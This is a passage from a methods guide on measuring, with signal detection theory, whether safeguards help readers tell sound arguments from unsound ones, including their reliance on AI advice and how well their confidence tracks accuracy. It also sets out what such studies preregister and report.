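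When both d′ and c rise, readers always accept fewer unsound arguments. They also accept fewer sound ones if c rises by more than half as much as d′. With Safeguard B, c rose by exactly half as much, so the hit rate stayed at 80%. When only c rises, the safeguard may still reduce mistakes if readers were too lenient to begin with.

The change can also go in the opposite direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with one interface and 77.4% with another, and overrode incorrect advice 43.8% and 35.4% of the time, respectively. From the first interface to the second, d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and c fell from −0.31 to −0.56, so people mainly followed more advice, both correct and incorrect. Because the AI was right in 75% of cases, the share of correct decisions rose from 62% to 67%. From that share alone,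 the second interface could seem to help people use advice more wisely.

Results from the second session can change how to interpret every pattern. If d′ is higher while readers have the guiding questions but not a week later, the questions work only as an aid, and designers would have to leave them in place. If c is still higher a week later, readers have remained more cautious, including about AI systems more reliable than the one tested.

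If d′ and c both rise, the researchers should also use the confidence ratings to check the widths of the curves.

### Does confidence track correctness?

Confidence ratings can also show whether readers know when they are likely to be wrong. A reader with a d′ of 1 and no bias is right 69% of the time. If this reader is confident only about arguments that fall more than one standard deviation from the cut-off, they will be right 82% of the time when confident and 61% when not. Another reader with the same d′ might be right 69% of the time at every level of confidence, and so could not use their confidence to decide which arguments to check.

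Meta-d′ measures how well a reader's confidence separates their correct verdicts from their incorrect ones. It is the d′ that someone who used confidence ideally would need to produce the reader's pattern of confidence ratings. It is in the same units as d′, so researchers often divide it by d′ to get the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the reader's confidence reflects all the information behind their verdicts, and 0 means that it reflects none.

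Dobbs and colleagues found that Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, but did not have more insight into their own accuracy. On a set of headlines balanced for political slant, Republicans had slightly higher M-ratios. A safeguard might therefore improve readers' ability to judge arguments without improving their insight into their own accuracy, or the reverse. For example, a second AI critic might leave d′ unchanged but make readers less sure of the verdicts they get wrong, so that they check those arguments first. A general warning might only make readers less confident in all their verdicts, which need not change meta-d′.

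These measures need a lot of data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them, including meta-d′ and the M-ratio, on existing datasets. In one test, Rahnev deliberately made confidence less informative by lowering it by a point on some correct answers and raising it by a point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. But when Rahnev altered confidence on 2% of the answers, the average fall was 0.35 times the measures' normal variation with 50 trials and 1.04 times with 400. A study with 40 arguments per reader can compare groups but gives little information about any one person.

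Rahnev also found that many measures of insight depend strongly on how well people do the task. A safeguard that raises d′ could therefore change such a measure even if readers' insight stayed the same. It makes sense to treat meta-d′ as a secondary result and to report how often readers in each group were right at each level of confidence.

### What to preregister and report

Researchers can get different results from the same data by choosing a different score. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 experiments in which 2,349 people made 32,776 judgments of whether someone was lying, and found that using the percentage of correct answers or signal detection measures could lead to inconsistent findings. Before collecting data, a team testing a safeguard should therefore publish a plan that names b3 and b2 as the main results.

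The plan should also fix the decisions that someone could otherwise adjust after seeing the answers:

- the smallest changes in d′ and c that would matter, and the alternative hypothesis for any Bayes factor
- the number of readers and the rules for excluding any of them
- the expert labels, and the rule for dropping disputed arguments
- the treatment of skipped arguments and of readers who miss the second session

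Seabrooke and colleagues give a good example of how to handle exclusions. They planned to exclude anyone who finished exceptionally fast, reported technical problems or did not complete the game, and nobody met those criteria. They also replaced four participants whom the survey software had flagged as likely bots, and stated that this was not part of the plan. They labelled their separate analyses of the two headline orders as unplanned too.

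If a study tests several safeguards against one control group, the plan should specify which comparison takes priority. For experiments like this, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* combined similar safeguards and used the most relevant one where they were too different to combine, with these choices recorded before the analysis was run.

The report should give H and F for every group in both sessions, along with d′, c and their confidence intervals. It should break the results down by type of flaw and, if the study measured readers' views, by whether the conclusion suits those views. Other researchers can calculate d′ and c from H and F, but they can't recover H and F from a difference score or an average rate of reliance. If the researchers also publish the texts, the expert labels and each reader's answers, others can check whether a gain in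 d′ depends on a few arguments with doubtful labels.
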